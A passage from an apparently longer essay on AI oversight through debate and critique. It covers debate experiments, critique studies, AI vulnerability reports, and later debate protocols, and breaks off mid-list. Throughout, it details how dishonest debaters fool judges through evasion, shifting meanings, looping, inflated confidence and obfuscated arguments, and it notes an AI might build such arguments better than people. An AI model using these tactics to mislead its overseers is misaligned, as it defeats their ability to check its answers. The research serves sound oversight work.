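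Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a careful grasp of concepts but little calculation. In the physics forum post *Icebergs in Baths*, neorich describes one about three baths, each full to the brim with an iceberg floating in it. One iceberg contains an air bubble, one a pocket of unfrozen water, and one a railway spike. The reader must say what happens to each water level when the ice melts. According to the book, the first two baths stay full and the third level drops, because the spike pushes aside its own weight in water while the ice keeps it afloat, but only its own volume once it sinks to the bottom.

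Another puzzle was about a circular train track. It seems to be the one 15ongm posted on the same forum, in which a streetcar coasts without friction around a large circle and then switches to a smaller one. Its speed stays the same because the rails push at right angles to its motion and so do no work on it. People might wrongly expect the streetcar to speed up for the same reason a skater spins faster when she pulls in her arms.

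A third puzzle, about a ball on a string, probably has a similar trap. Wesleyan University's *1Q40.26 Pulling on the Whirligig* describes a classroom demonstration with two versions. The circling ball keeps its speed if the string winds itself around a rod, but speeds up if someone pulls the string in through a hole in the table.

Judges recruited from online task marketplaces tended to rush or reason poorly, so Barnes and Christiano eventually accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. In August 2020, Barnes used *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* to advertise for dishonest debaters who were "very good at argumentation and deception". Trained honest debaters could earn $30 an hour. By then, judges had five minutes and ruled only on the last round.

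Barnes and Christiano do not report how many debates they ran, how many questions they used, or how often the judges were right, so their evidence is a series of worked examples. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what they did. The team would try a set of rules, look for a way to cheat, and change the rules.

### The first tricks and the rules against them

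The team began with free-form debates, in which debaters took turns writing short statements. The debates did not work reliably even when the judges were smart and motivated, could question the debaters, and spent about an hour on each debate.

One reason was that dishonest debaters could evade questions. In an iceberg debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. The team responded with structured rounds, in which each debater supported an answer with two to four short claims and the opponent objected to particular claims. The next round covered only one of those objections, and the judge decided the whole debate based on the final round.

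The rounds also made it easier to mislead with ambiguous words. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a debater who claims that there are five primes up to 10, two of them "between 5 and 10". There are really four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. If "between" includes 5, there are two primes in that range, but the argument has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, there is only one. The debater can wait to see which part of the argument the opponent attacks and then choose the meaning that makes that part true.

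The meaning of "the iceberg" shifted in the same way. One debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. This argument works only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone in one step and the ice plus the air in another. The honest debater could see the trick, but often could not make a judge understand it in the 250 characters available.

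The solution was cross-examination. A copy of each debater is saved immediately after it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it cannot choose a meaning to avoid the attack. If its answers are consistent, the opponent attacks the step that this meaning makes false; otherwise, the opponent shows the judge the conflicting answers. Saving a copy is easy with an AI model. For human debaters, the researchers used substitutes, such as bringing in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the original statement.

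A third trick was looping. When a random draw decided which debater chose the next topic, a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question, so the debate never reached anything the judge could settle. The team made debaters give up a small part of their score each time they chose. As Barnes explained to Filan, an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can choose several times, reach it, and gain more by winning than they gave up. A dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points because there is no mistake to find.

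The last of these problems was overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever was closer to the truth, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore used a scoring rule under which debaters do best on average by stating their real beliefs.

A standard rule of this kind gives each debater the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. The dishonest debater scores 0.02 more than the honest one if the claim is true and 5.3 less if it is false. On average, the honest debater scores about 0.09 more.

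In the cases of evasion and ambiguity, the honest debater had found the flaw but the judge could not confirm it. The same kind of failure sets the verifiable-flaw ceiling, and better rules did a lot to remove it from these debates. Cross-examination, for example, let the honest debater show the judge two contradictory quotes instead of arguing a subtle point about the meaning of a word. But the rules help in this way only if the honest debater knows which step of the argument to attack.

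### Arguments the rules did not stop

Barnes found an early example of the obfuscated arguments problem while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. As the honest debater, Barnes was sure that without friction they would squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, Barnes appealed to Bernoulli's principle, which says that a fluid's pressure is lower where it moves faster. This suggested that one pipe had higher pressure and should therefore squirt further.

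Barnes played both debaters, so they had the same knowledge and ability. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure that the argument was wrong but could not point to the flaw. The flaw is probably in the step from pressure to distance, because water under higher pressure inside a pipe also moves more slowly there, and the two differences cancel by the time the water comes out.

A judge might still have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it is simpler, but Barnes and colleagues did not want to rely on this. They wanted judges to decide a debate on one very small claim, because weighing two large arguments against each other is unlikely to work in subjects the judge doesn't understand.

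They also describe a counting game that is harder for the honest debater than the prime-counting game of Irving and colleagues. The debaters know the exact count for one large range and can count very small ranges, but can only estimate those in between. The dishonest debater claims a total that is 8 too high and, at each split, spreads the excess evenly over the two halves. The honest debater knows that the total is wrong but can't tell which half to attack. After 13 splits, there are 8,192 small ranges with about 8 errors among them. A debate that follows a random path to one of these ranges has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending at an error.

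For questions in ordinary language, Barnes and Christiano use the same method as in formal logic, splitting each claim into an uncertain subclaim and the claim that this subclaim implies the answer. The subclaim should have a high chance of being true if the dishonest debater's answer is right, and about a 50% chance if it is wrong. It also has to support the debater's case and sound like something an honest debater might say. After many repetitions, the dishonest debater either is defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that a false answer is easy to derive from them.

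Barnes and Christiano say they could do this for all their physics questions, and they published three of the resulting arguments, about the iceberg, the train track and the ball on a string, as tree diagrams. Each node in a tree is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer. The dishonest answers to the questions below a node should together establish the dishonest answer at that node. In one tree, the dishonest answer at the top is "It speeds up", and the dishonest debater supports it by answering "yes" to two questions below it.

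A tree can go wrong because one of these answers is false, or because the answers below a node do not imply the one above. Barnes and Christiano found no easier way to locate the mistake than checking every node. At the early splits, they could not tell which half contained it.

The honest debater understands the puzzle, but that knowledge may be of little use against this particular argument. Someone who knows that the streetcar keeps its speed because the rails do no work can be certain that "It speeds up" is wrong without knowing whether the mistake is in a claim about forces or in one about angular momentum several levels further down. In the tree about the ball, the honest debater doubted every part equally. A commenter pointed out that these were the probabilities you would give if you knew only that the conclusion was false.

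The earlier rules don't help much here. Cross-examination makes the dishonest debater commit to the details of the argument, but the honest debater still can't tell which detail is wrong. The payment rule may even hurt the honest debater, who pays to choose a branch without knowing which one leads to the mistake.

Obfuscation can also work in free-form debates, but Barnes and Christiano found it less clear that it helps a dishonest debater there, because changing the subject and deliberate misunderstanding are easier. Obfuscation became important once the rules made those tricks difficult.

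### Honest arguments that look the same

A judge could defend against obfuscation by distrusting long arguments in which one mistake would ruin the conclusion. To see whether this would work, Barnes and Christiano drew parts of the honest arguments for the train and iceberg puzzles. The train argument already had about 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded. The iceberg argument had more than 20, and only one branch had reached a leaf.

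The debaters also disagreed very little about the leaves. In the train argument, their largest disagreement was roughly 100% versus 96%. Barnes and Christiano note that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to expect of a judge.

The logarithmic rule shows where a number like this comes from. Suppose the honest debater gives a true claim a 99.99% chance and the dishonest debater gives it 96%. The honest debater scores 0.04 more than the dishonest debater if the claim is true and 6.0 less if it is false. A judge who tries to reward the better estimate should therefore favour the honest debater only if they are at least 99.3% sure the claim is true. A judge who is 98% sure should rule for the dishonest debater, even though the claim is true.

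Small doubts also add up. If an argument needs 60 independent steps and the judge is 99% sure of each, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99^60, or about 55%. At 99.9% per step, it would be about 94%. A judge who cannot get past 99% therefore has little reason to trust the honest argument, even after checking every step and finding nothing wrong.

In the iceberg tree, the honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had evaluated a particular node. Barnes and Christiano say they would have had to restructure that part of the argument to cover gravity, buoyancy in water and buoyancy in air.

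The air bubble case confused neorich in the forum thread, who found the book's explanation reasonable but also had an argument against it. The air in the bubble has weight, so it pushes the iceberg slightly deeper. When the ice melts, the air escapes and its weight no longer presses on the water, so the water level should fall.

This leaves out the air around the iceberg. The bubble makes the iceberg bigger, so the iceberg displaces more air. That extra air weighs as much as the air in the bubble, so the two effects cancel. The first reply pointed out that the argument would work only if the bubble weighed more than an equal volume of the surrounding air, but neorich wrote back to ask why that comparison mattered. The other user had found the flaw, but neorich, though intelligent and willing to listen, could not yet confirm it.

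### Suspicions that an expert cannot explain

In the discussion of the 2020 report, one of the researchers noted that an obfuscated argument only has to avoid looking suspicious to the judge. The honest debater may find it very suspicious, but that doesn't help unless they can give a reason the judge can check.

In the interview with Filan, Barnes gave an example of such a suspicion. In a debate about mechanics, Barnes might find a complicated argument about forces fishy, since arguments about energy are usually simpler. But in quantum physics, Barnes would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. A judge who knows little physics is in that position even with the iceberg.

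A commenter on the report suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. The researcher agreed that this was the obvious next step but expected it to be difficult, because the honest debater's reason might be that they have done many physics problems and the opponent's approach feels as if it will get messy. To check this, the judge would need to have done the problems too, or to go through the debater's experience case by case.

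Here the judge's limits make the obfuscated arguments problem worse. The honest debater cannot find a false step, but can tell that the argument as a whole is an unreliable kind. If the judge could confirm that, the dishonest debater would lose even if no one found the false step.

### From exponentially long arguments to ones a debater can write out

The finding also reduced what debate could achieve in theory. The version that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 could solve the problems in PSPACE, which need only a moderate amount of memory, if both sides played perfectly. It could not solve problems outside PSPACE, because someone with enough memory for a single transcript could in principle play through every possible debate, one after another, and work out who wins.

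Cross-examination raised the limit to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, even if the solutions are exponentially long. For example, the dishonest debater might make a false claim about the result of a computation so large that the judge can't read even one intermediate state. The honest debater can ask saved copies of the opponent about any single bit of any state. The copies aren't told why they are being asked, so they can only be consistent if they answer as though the opponent had written down the whole computation in advance. The honest debater then finds two neighbouring states where the second doesn't follow from the first, and the judge checks this by comparing a few bits.

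Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, which Barnes and Christiano never expected real systems to have. They hoped an AI would have compact ways of thinking about some enormous problems and could unpack only the parts the judge needed to see. An argument with 2^60 steps, about a billion billion, would then take only 60 rounds.

Obfuscated arguments undermine this hope, because a compact way of knowing the answer may not help the AI find the mistake in someone else's long argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can essentially trust only what the honest debater could verify with its own computing power. For debaters limited to polynomial time, this limits the judge to problems in MA, where one side must be able to write out the whole proof.

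A commenter proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, so that each could quote the other's unsupported passages. One of the researchers replied that this works and is close to how they imagined running debate in practice. But it covers only arguments short enough to write down. A debater with time to write a million steps could defend a million-step argument this way, but the 60-round shortcut through a longer argument would not help them.

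Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions need arguments longer or more fragile than this. They saw two ways forward. One was to find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate flaws. The other was to find a way to trust what a model has learned from data without making it defend each conclusion in a debate.

### How firm the finding is

Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can do this. The team wrote and reviewed several obfuscated arguments, and judged that someone could become good at producing them with practice. Barnes was pessimistic, but did not think that others should necessarily be convinced.

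When a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, one of the researchers answered "not systematically" and hoped that someone would run the experiment. In a simple version, physicists who had never seen the trees would search both dishonest and honest ones for mistakes. The researchers would then compare how often the physicists found the real flaw with how often they objected to a sound step. No one seems to have published such a test since. Even if the physicists reliably found the flaws, some doubt would remain about AI, because, as the researcher pointed out, a model might be better than people at building these arguments.

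The later plan in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* offers a partial defence. It allows a debate to end undecided if neither side makes a complete and convincing case, so that an obfuscated argument does not force the judge into a wrong verdict. The experiments did not test this, because the judge had to choose one of two answers. The judge, a version of the AI model Claude 2, was answering questions about a text it could not see. After training, it was right 77.7% of the time with the debaters' arguments, compared with 67.0% for a judge trained without them.

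A judge who left debates undecided out of caution would also fail to accept many true answers, because an honest argument with dozens of steps can look just like an obfuscated one.

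## OpenAI's critique experiments and what they could measure

The physics debates produced arguments to study but no counts of right and wrong verdicts. In 2022 OpenAI published an experiment that had such counts and used a task ordinary people could do. Saunders and colleagues trained language models to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticize such summaries. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the kingdom was in a video game. The same model wrote summaries and critiques, so the critic had all the knowledge the author had.

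### Six conditions and eight critiques

For each question, the researchers collected three summaries: one written by the model, one written honestly by a person, and one written by the same person with a deliberate flaw that was meant to be hard to detect. Paid reviewers, called labelers, then listed as many flaws in a summary as they could find, either alone or with the model's help. This made six conditions per question, and a different labeler took each one.

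Assisted labelers saw up to eight distinct critiques from the model, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each one was. They could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it, but they edited only 15% of those they adopted.

Help made the labelers more critical. With help, they found flaws in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without it, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. They took about the same amount of time either way.

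However, the labelers might simply have been accepting bad critiques. To check this, the researchers used the deliberately flawed summaries. The people who wrote those summaries had recorded each intended flaw, and they later checked whether the labelers had found it. Labelers found it 45% of the time with help from critiques and 27% without.

One of the texts was about a girl called Yafa. The honest summary said Israeli soldiers came to take her father in the winter of 1990, and the misleading one said they came for her mother. Anyone who reads the relevant sentence of the text can confirm that the misleading summary is wrong, and one labeler noticed the error without help.

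This is why we can learn a lot from the experiment about locating flaws but little about the verifiable-flaw ceiling. The texts were roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words long, so a labeler could miss a wrong detail but easily check it once a critique pointed it out. The ceiling would appear only with flaws that labelers could not confirm even with a critique's help, and nobody had planted any of those. OpenAI described the task as one that people understand well and finish in about ten minutes.

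Labelers with help still missed 55% of the intended flaws. In some of these cases, the eight critiques may not have named the flaw, while in others the labeler may have passed over a critique that did, which would be a failure to confirm. The 45% detection rate doesn't distinguish between these cases. The researchers released the critiques each labeler saw and the ones each adopted, so someone could read them to tell the cases apart.

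The evidence on false accusations is also incomplete. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the labelers' criticisms valid when the labelers had help, and 73% when they did not. But labelers with help wrote more criticisms, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. We can't use these figures to work out how often labelers accepted a false critique, because we would also need to know how many false critiques they saw and rejected.

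Saunders and colleagues first tried a task closer to what training usually requires, in which a labeler picks the better of two answers. They treated the combined verdict of five people as correct. Critiques written by humans improved the labelers' choices, but the improvement from the model's critiques was too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers then switched to listing flaws, where they thought the effect of critiques would be easiest to measure.

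### The gap between detecting and explaining a flaw

A critic is most useful if it can explain every flaw it detects. Saunders and colleagues tested how far their models were from this by comparing two ways of choosing the better of two summaries written by the same model.

One way to choose between summaries uses the model as a classifier. The model answers yes or no to whether each summary has a flaw, and the summary for which "yes" is less likely is chosen. The other way uses critiques. The model criticizes each summary, a person rates how valid and severe each critique is, and the summary with the less damaging critique is chosen. The discriminator-critique gap is the quality of the summaries chosen by the classifier minus the quality of those chosen through critiques.

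One of the researchers' measures of quality was how often people preferred the chosen summary to one picked at random from the same pair, with ties counting as half. A perfect chooser would score 75%, because the random pick would be the same summary half the time. Choosing by coin flip would score 50%. If the classifier chose the better summary in 80% of pairs, it would score 65%. If critiques led to the better summary in 70% of pairs, they would score 60%, five points lower.

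They also measured the gap on artificial tasks in which a program, instead of a person, checked the critiques. The results varied by task:

| Task | What a critique has to name | Which method chose better answers |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing one aspect of a text | a flaw in the summary | the classifier |
| 3-SAT (choosing true or false for each variable so that every condition on a list holds) | a condition that fails | the classifier |
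| Adding two six-digit numbers | a wrong digit | critiques |
| Answering several questions about a text | a question with a wrong answer | critiques |

As the models became more capable, the gap on summaries stayed about the same. The gap can arise because the model can't name the flaw, because it can but doesn't, or because a person fails to confirm a correct critique. Only the third cause is the verifiable-flaw ceiling.

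The 3-SAT result can't be due to the ceiling, because the program recognized every correct critique. In one example, a condition required that g be false, or f be true, or a be true, but the answer made g true and both f and a false, so a critic only had to name that condition. The classifier could often tell that an answer was wrong when the critic could not name a condition that failed. In those cases the critic failed to locate a flaw that anyone could have found by checking the conditions one by one.

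On summaries, what the critic was trained to do may be part of the explanation. The models learned by imitating human critiques and were not rewarded for naming the worst flaw. All five critiques the model wrote of a summary about Mike Pompeo's view of human rights were about the spelling of "principals". From these we can't tell whether the model had noticed anything more serious. People made better choices when they saw eight critiques of each summary instead of one, but their choices still seemed worse than the classifier's.

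The people who rated the critiques were not entirely consistent either. When the question was what was strange about a story, they rated the critique that the answer "could mention the Transitioners", a group in the story, as helpful, but not the critique that it "should mention the Transitioners". If a rater rejects a good critique in this way, the gap grows even though the model found and stated the flaw.

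The gap can also be too small. A critic can offer a low-confidence guess and leave the checker to reject it if it is wrong, whereas the classifier has to rely on its own estimate. Saunders and colleagues suspect this is why critiques did better on the easy artificial tasks. So a task could have a gap of zero and still contain flaws that the model can't explain.

To see what would happen without a human checker, OpenAI's researchers used the model's own estimate of a critique's helpfulness to choose between honest and misleading summaries. Picking the most helpful critique from a larger set made these choices more accurate, but their accuracy levelled off below the classifier's. One possible reason is that a correct complaint about spelling can count as helpful even if the summary is otherwise excellent.

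### The limits that Saunders and colleagues described

The 2022 paper described the ceiling but did not measure it. Saunders and colleagues warned that people may be unable to tell misleading critiques of good answers from good critiques of poor ones. Labelers agreed with each other about 75% of the time when comparing two critiques, and about as often when comparing two answers. If critiques were much easier to judge than answers, we might expect labelers to agree about them more often. But the similar rates are only weak evidence that critiques aren't much easier to judge, because labelers can also disagree about which of two valid critiques is more useful.

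They also pointed out that for some tasks, no helper task may be easier to judge than the original. To judge a plan for dealing with climate change, a person may need answers to complex economic questions. Judging those answers may require predictions about the effects of climate change, which are no easier to judge than the plan. A critic could correctly say that the plan rests on a bad forecast, but the judge would then have to evaluate that forecast.

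### CriticGPT and bugs that the raters already knew about

In 2024, OpenAI applied the same idea to code with CriticGPT, the model that flagged the insecure file-path check. Unlike the 2022 critics, CriticGPT learned from people's ratings of its critiques, so its training depended on how well the raters could recognize a good critique.

McAleese and colleagues wrote that contractors might struggle to judge critiques that make obscure claims. To address this, they had each contractor add a subtle bug to code written by ChatGPT and describe it as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractor then ranked several critiques of that code, already knowing one bug that a good critique should mention.

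Raters agreed with each other more often when they had a description of the bug, and critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse. The description in effect avoided the ceiling by giving the judge part of the answer. This is possible only if someone already knows about the flaw, so the experiments don't show what happens when a critic finds one that no rater knew about or can follow.

The tests were similarly limited to bugs that people could confirm. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself, but a person had already noticed and explained each of those bugs.

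In another test, which was closer to real oversight, McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the second reviewer said the critic had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second reviewers saw no critique, they gave "flawless" answers similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

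The critic was probably exposing real flaws that the first reviewers had missed. But nobody had planted the flaws, so there was no record to check the second reviewers' judgments against. Some of the 24% may be cases where a false critique persuaded them. The other 76% may include real flaws they failed to recognize, along with false alarms and trivial complaints.

When contractors wrote reviews starting from CriticGPT's comments, they often deleted some of them. The resulting reviews had fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own, but more than reviews by people working alone. McAleese and colleagues suggested that a single critique may be much weaker than a procedure such as debate, in which the critic can explain the problem further.

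### Errors in research papers

More recent critics can review whole research papers. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 published AI papers. It reported an average of 4.7 objective mistakes per paper, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text. The researchers reviewed 316 of the reported mistakes, drawn from 60 papers, and upheld 263 (83%).

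One paper reported training a model on the first 15 million pairs of a 30-million-pair dataset. The checker objected that the dataset has only about 0.3 million pairs, and the reviewer agreed. Anyone who can look up the dataset can easily confirm this. Deciding whether a mistake matters is harder. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker marked 76 as potentially serious and the human reviewers marked 86, but they agreed on only 62.

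The 83% figure doesn't measure how well the reviewers could tell true accusations from false ones. They were researchers in the field, so they were probably good at it, but testing this would have required giving them some accusations known to be false.

Much of the other recent evidence is about locating errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The other seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A missing sentence may be harder to notice than a wrong one because the reader has no text to object to. Litvak did not measure how often the systems reported errors that weren't there.

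Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, did measure this, using papers in astrophysics and machine learning. Most of the twelve systems had false-positive rates below 10%, and false alarms came mainly from objections to the mathematics. However, AI models and programs decided which objections were false, and the researchers compared their pipeline with a human's judgments on only one paper. So we can learn little from the study about how well people would have judged the same objections.

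In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether a claimed error is easier to judge than a whole argument, using research-level mathematics. They asked an AI model to judge either a whole solution or one specific error that a critic claimed to have found in it. They scored the model by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen bad case as worse than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on claimed errors.

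This supports the assumption behind critique, at least for that judge and those problems. The same system also found errors in published papers, which the papers' authors later confirmed. An author is close to an ideal judge of such errors, because they understand the work and only need to be shown where it fails. A supervisor who relies on AI for work beyond their own understanding would find it much harder to judge whether a reported error is real.

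*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) provides the closest measurement of how people in that position behave, though it tested suggested answers instead of reported flaws. People answered difficult questions after seeing an AI model's two leading answers. They adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. By the same calculation as for the abc dispute, if a suggestion had a 50% chance of being right, learning that someone adopted it would raise that chance to only 56%.

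Nobody seems to have published both rates for people who judge AI-reported flaws in difficult work. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes using an AI model to look for errors in economic theory. Its author, an economist, had to sort the real objections from the false alarms by hand, and calls this sorting "a point of failure I did not measure".

### Software vulnerabilities in 2026

Saunders and colleagues imagined a common security vulnerability that no human knew about. A classifier trained on human labels couldn't learn to recognize it, because people would label vulnerable code as safe. But a critic might point it out, and people might then be able to verify it.

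AI models now look for software vulnerabilities on a large scale. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that AI models' scores on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Since April 2026, Anthropic has run Project Glasswing, which uses its strongest models to look for vulnerabilities in important software. Much of this software is open source, and the people who maintain it have to decide what to do about each report.

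One finding concerned PostgreSQL, a widely used database. Before logging in, a user's program can request either of two kinds of encryption from the server. Claude found that if the program keeps alternating between the two requests, the server's start-up code calls itself without limit. A maintainer can test this by sending the requests to a spare server and seeing whether it crashes.

A working exploit is an input or program that carries out the attack. It is a certificate, like a factor of a large number, because the maintainer only has to run it to check the claim. A report without an exploit takes much more work to check. Suppose it says that a number in a file could become too large for the memory set aside for it. The maintainer has to find out whether an attacker could supply such a number, or whether an earlier check would always stop it.

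Even a crash may not prove that there is a vulnerability. It shows that there is a bug, but if an attacker can't normally reach the faulty code, maintainers can reasonably decide that the bug isn't a vulnerability.

### How the reports are confirmed

Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce the findings, judge whether they are real, and write reports for the maintainers. Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals on a dashboard. By 2 November 2026, its models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed).

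The results were very different for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low-severity vulnerabilities. The other nine still awaited assessment, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He had therefore rejected 19 of the 25 reports he had decided on, or 76%.

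These figures don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the firms' 94.2% includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Stenberg asked whether each report described a vulnerability in curl, and his sample was small and came from a single project. But the comparison shows how much a confirmation rate can depend on who judges the reports and what they are confirming.

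Both kinds of judge can also be wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that a firm may have wrongly marked a finding as real or false. Stenberg may have rejected a real vulnerability, and a working exploit would be the surest way to show that.

### How much of the backlog is confirming and how much is repairing

Poireault reports that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Of these, 217 were marked as fixed, 4,866 as reported to maintainers, 193 as waiting to be reported, 1,654 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. Garrity concluded that the project was overwhelming maintainers.

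The ledger lists only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so it leaves out most of the candidates that no one has checked. Anthropic's dashboard covers all of them, and subtracting its totals gives a rough picture of where they were on 2 November:

| Where the finding was | Number | What it needed next |
|---|---|---|
| Not reviewed by a firm and not reported | about 28,400 | confirming |
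| Reported to maintainers without a firm's review | 3,225 | confirming, then repairing if real |
| Confirmed by a firm but not yet reported | up to 4,147 | reporting, then repairing |
| Confirmed by a firm and reported | 1,862 | repairing |
| Rejected by a firm | 367 | nothing |

If the firms had not reviewed any of the reports that Anthropic sent directly, as the subtraction assumes, about 83% of the findings had not been independently checked. Many will turn out to be duplicates or false alarms, but someone has to establish that, so most of the backlog, by number, consists of findings that still need to be confirmed. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in October, when it said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate".

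Repairs are also slow. According to the dashboard, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 findings reported to them, or about 12%. This is higher than the 217 fixes in Garrity's count, perhaps because fixes take longer to appear in the ledger. On either count, thousands of reported findings remained unfixed. If the firms confirmed everything immediately, most of the queue would move to the maintainers.

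The dashboard doesn't show how many unpatched reports are waiting for a maintainer to confirm them and how many are waiting for a repair. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 reports, but a response doesn't mean they agreed the bug was real. The figures also don't cover everything the project has achieved. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may use the models to find and quietly fix flaws in their own software, which outsiders can't count.

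The pace of reporting has risen quickly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 projects, according to dashboard text that Coopersmith (2026) shared with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November it had reported more than three times as many, in 680 projects. In October it also launched a scanner that lets maintainers request findings. Maintainers who use it don't have to wait for security firms to confirm the findings, but they have to do that work themselves, in addition to the repairs.

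In this case the AI can usually say where the supposed flaw is, and nobody has built a misleading argument to hide it. Too few people have the time and skill to confirm that the flaw is real. Most of the accusations are what Marro and colleagues call unresolved, and a better critic would produce more of these unless it also made each accusation quicker to check.

Maintainers could require a working exploit with every report. This would let them confirm reports much faster, but they would miss any real vulnerability that the AI found and could not exploit.

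## Two debate protocols built to defeat obfuscation

An AI that reports a software vulnerability can usually point to the lines of code it means, but an honest debater who faces an obfuscated argument has no specific flaw to show the judge. Better debate rules did not fix this in the 2020 physics debates. Two later protocols change what the debaters have to do. In doubly-efficient debate, the debater who makes an argument has to write out every step, so an honest opponent can find the false one by reading. In prover-estimator debate, the opponent only has to say how likely each part is to be wrong, without finding the false step.

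### Writing out every step

A commenter on the 2020 report had suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved a theorem about a similar procedure. One debater, Alice, writes out the complete argument for her answer. The other, Bob, names one step he thinks is wrong. The judge checks only that step, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

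Suppose a careful person could check the argument in T steps, some of which call for human judgment. The theorem guarantees that the honest debater can win in roughly T × log T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments the judge needs doesn't grow with T. The protocol is "doubly" efficient because it limits the honest debater's work as well as the judge's, whereas the 2018 proposal limited only the judge's.

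For example, suppose an argument has 1,048,576 steps, one of them false. In a recursive debate, Alice would write out only one path through the argument, but in this protocol she has to write out every step. Bob can go through the steps one by one, predicting what a human judge would say about each, and he finds the false one with about as much work as Alice spent on writing. To argue that RSA-2048 has no factors, Alice would have to go through the possible factors individually, and there are far too many to write down.

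The judge reads very little of all this. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how little in *Debate is efficient with your time*, assuming debaters with unlimited computing power. Suppose the dispute is about the output of a logic circuit with 1,048,576 gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one gate that he says is wrong, which takes 20 bits. The judge reads those 20 bits and three more, for the value of the gate and its two inputs. The judge then only has to check a single logic gate, which anyone can do. The result is about how much the judge has to read, and it doesn't make a hard step easier to judge.

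### What the theorem assumes and what it costs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers any yes-or-no question in one step. In the simplest version, its answers are correct by definition, so the judge can always confirm a flaw that Bob has named.

A second version allows for differences of opinion. In the paper's example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and leaves out one study because its methods are clearly flawed. People may disagree, so she states the probability that a person would agree with her, say 75%. If Bob objects, several human raters judge the question, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75%.

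The number of raters is constant but large. With the paper's constants, one objection takes about 20 million answers even if the conclusion depends on a single human opinion. A practical version would presumably use far fewer and give up some certainty.

This version also needs a conclusion that isn't too sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. In an argument with 10,000 steps, Alice could misstate each probability by 0.0001, which no realistic survey would detect, and the errors might add up to a different answer. The theorem therefore assumes a limit on how far small errors can move the conclusion, and the number of answers needed grows with the square of that limit. The paper leaves open what happens when the oracle answers some questions incorrectly.

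The main drawback is length. A programmer AI would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The protocol also can't handle arguments too long to write out, which were the original reason for using recursion.

### How prover-estimator debate works

Prover-estimator debate brings recursion back. Alice is the prover, who makes the argument, and Bob is the estimator. In outline, the game goes like this:

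1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how likely her answer is to be right.
2. Alice splits her claim into subclaims.
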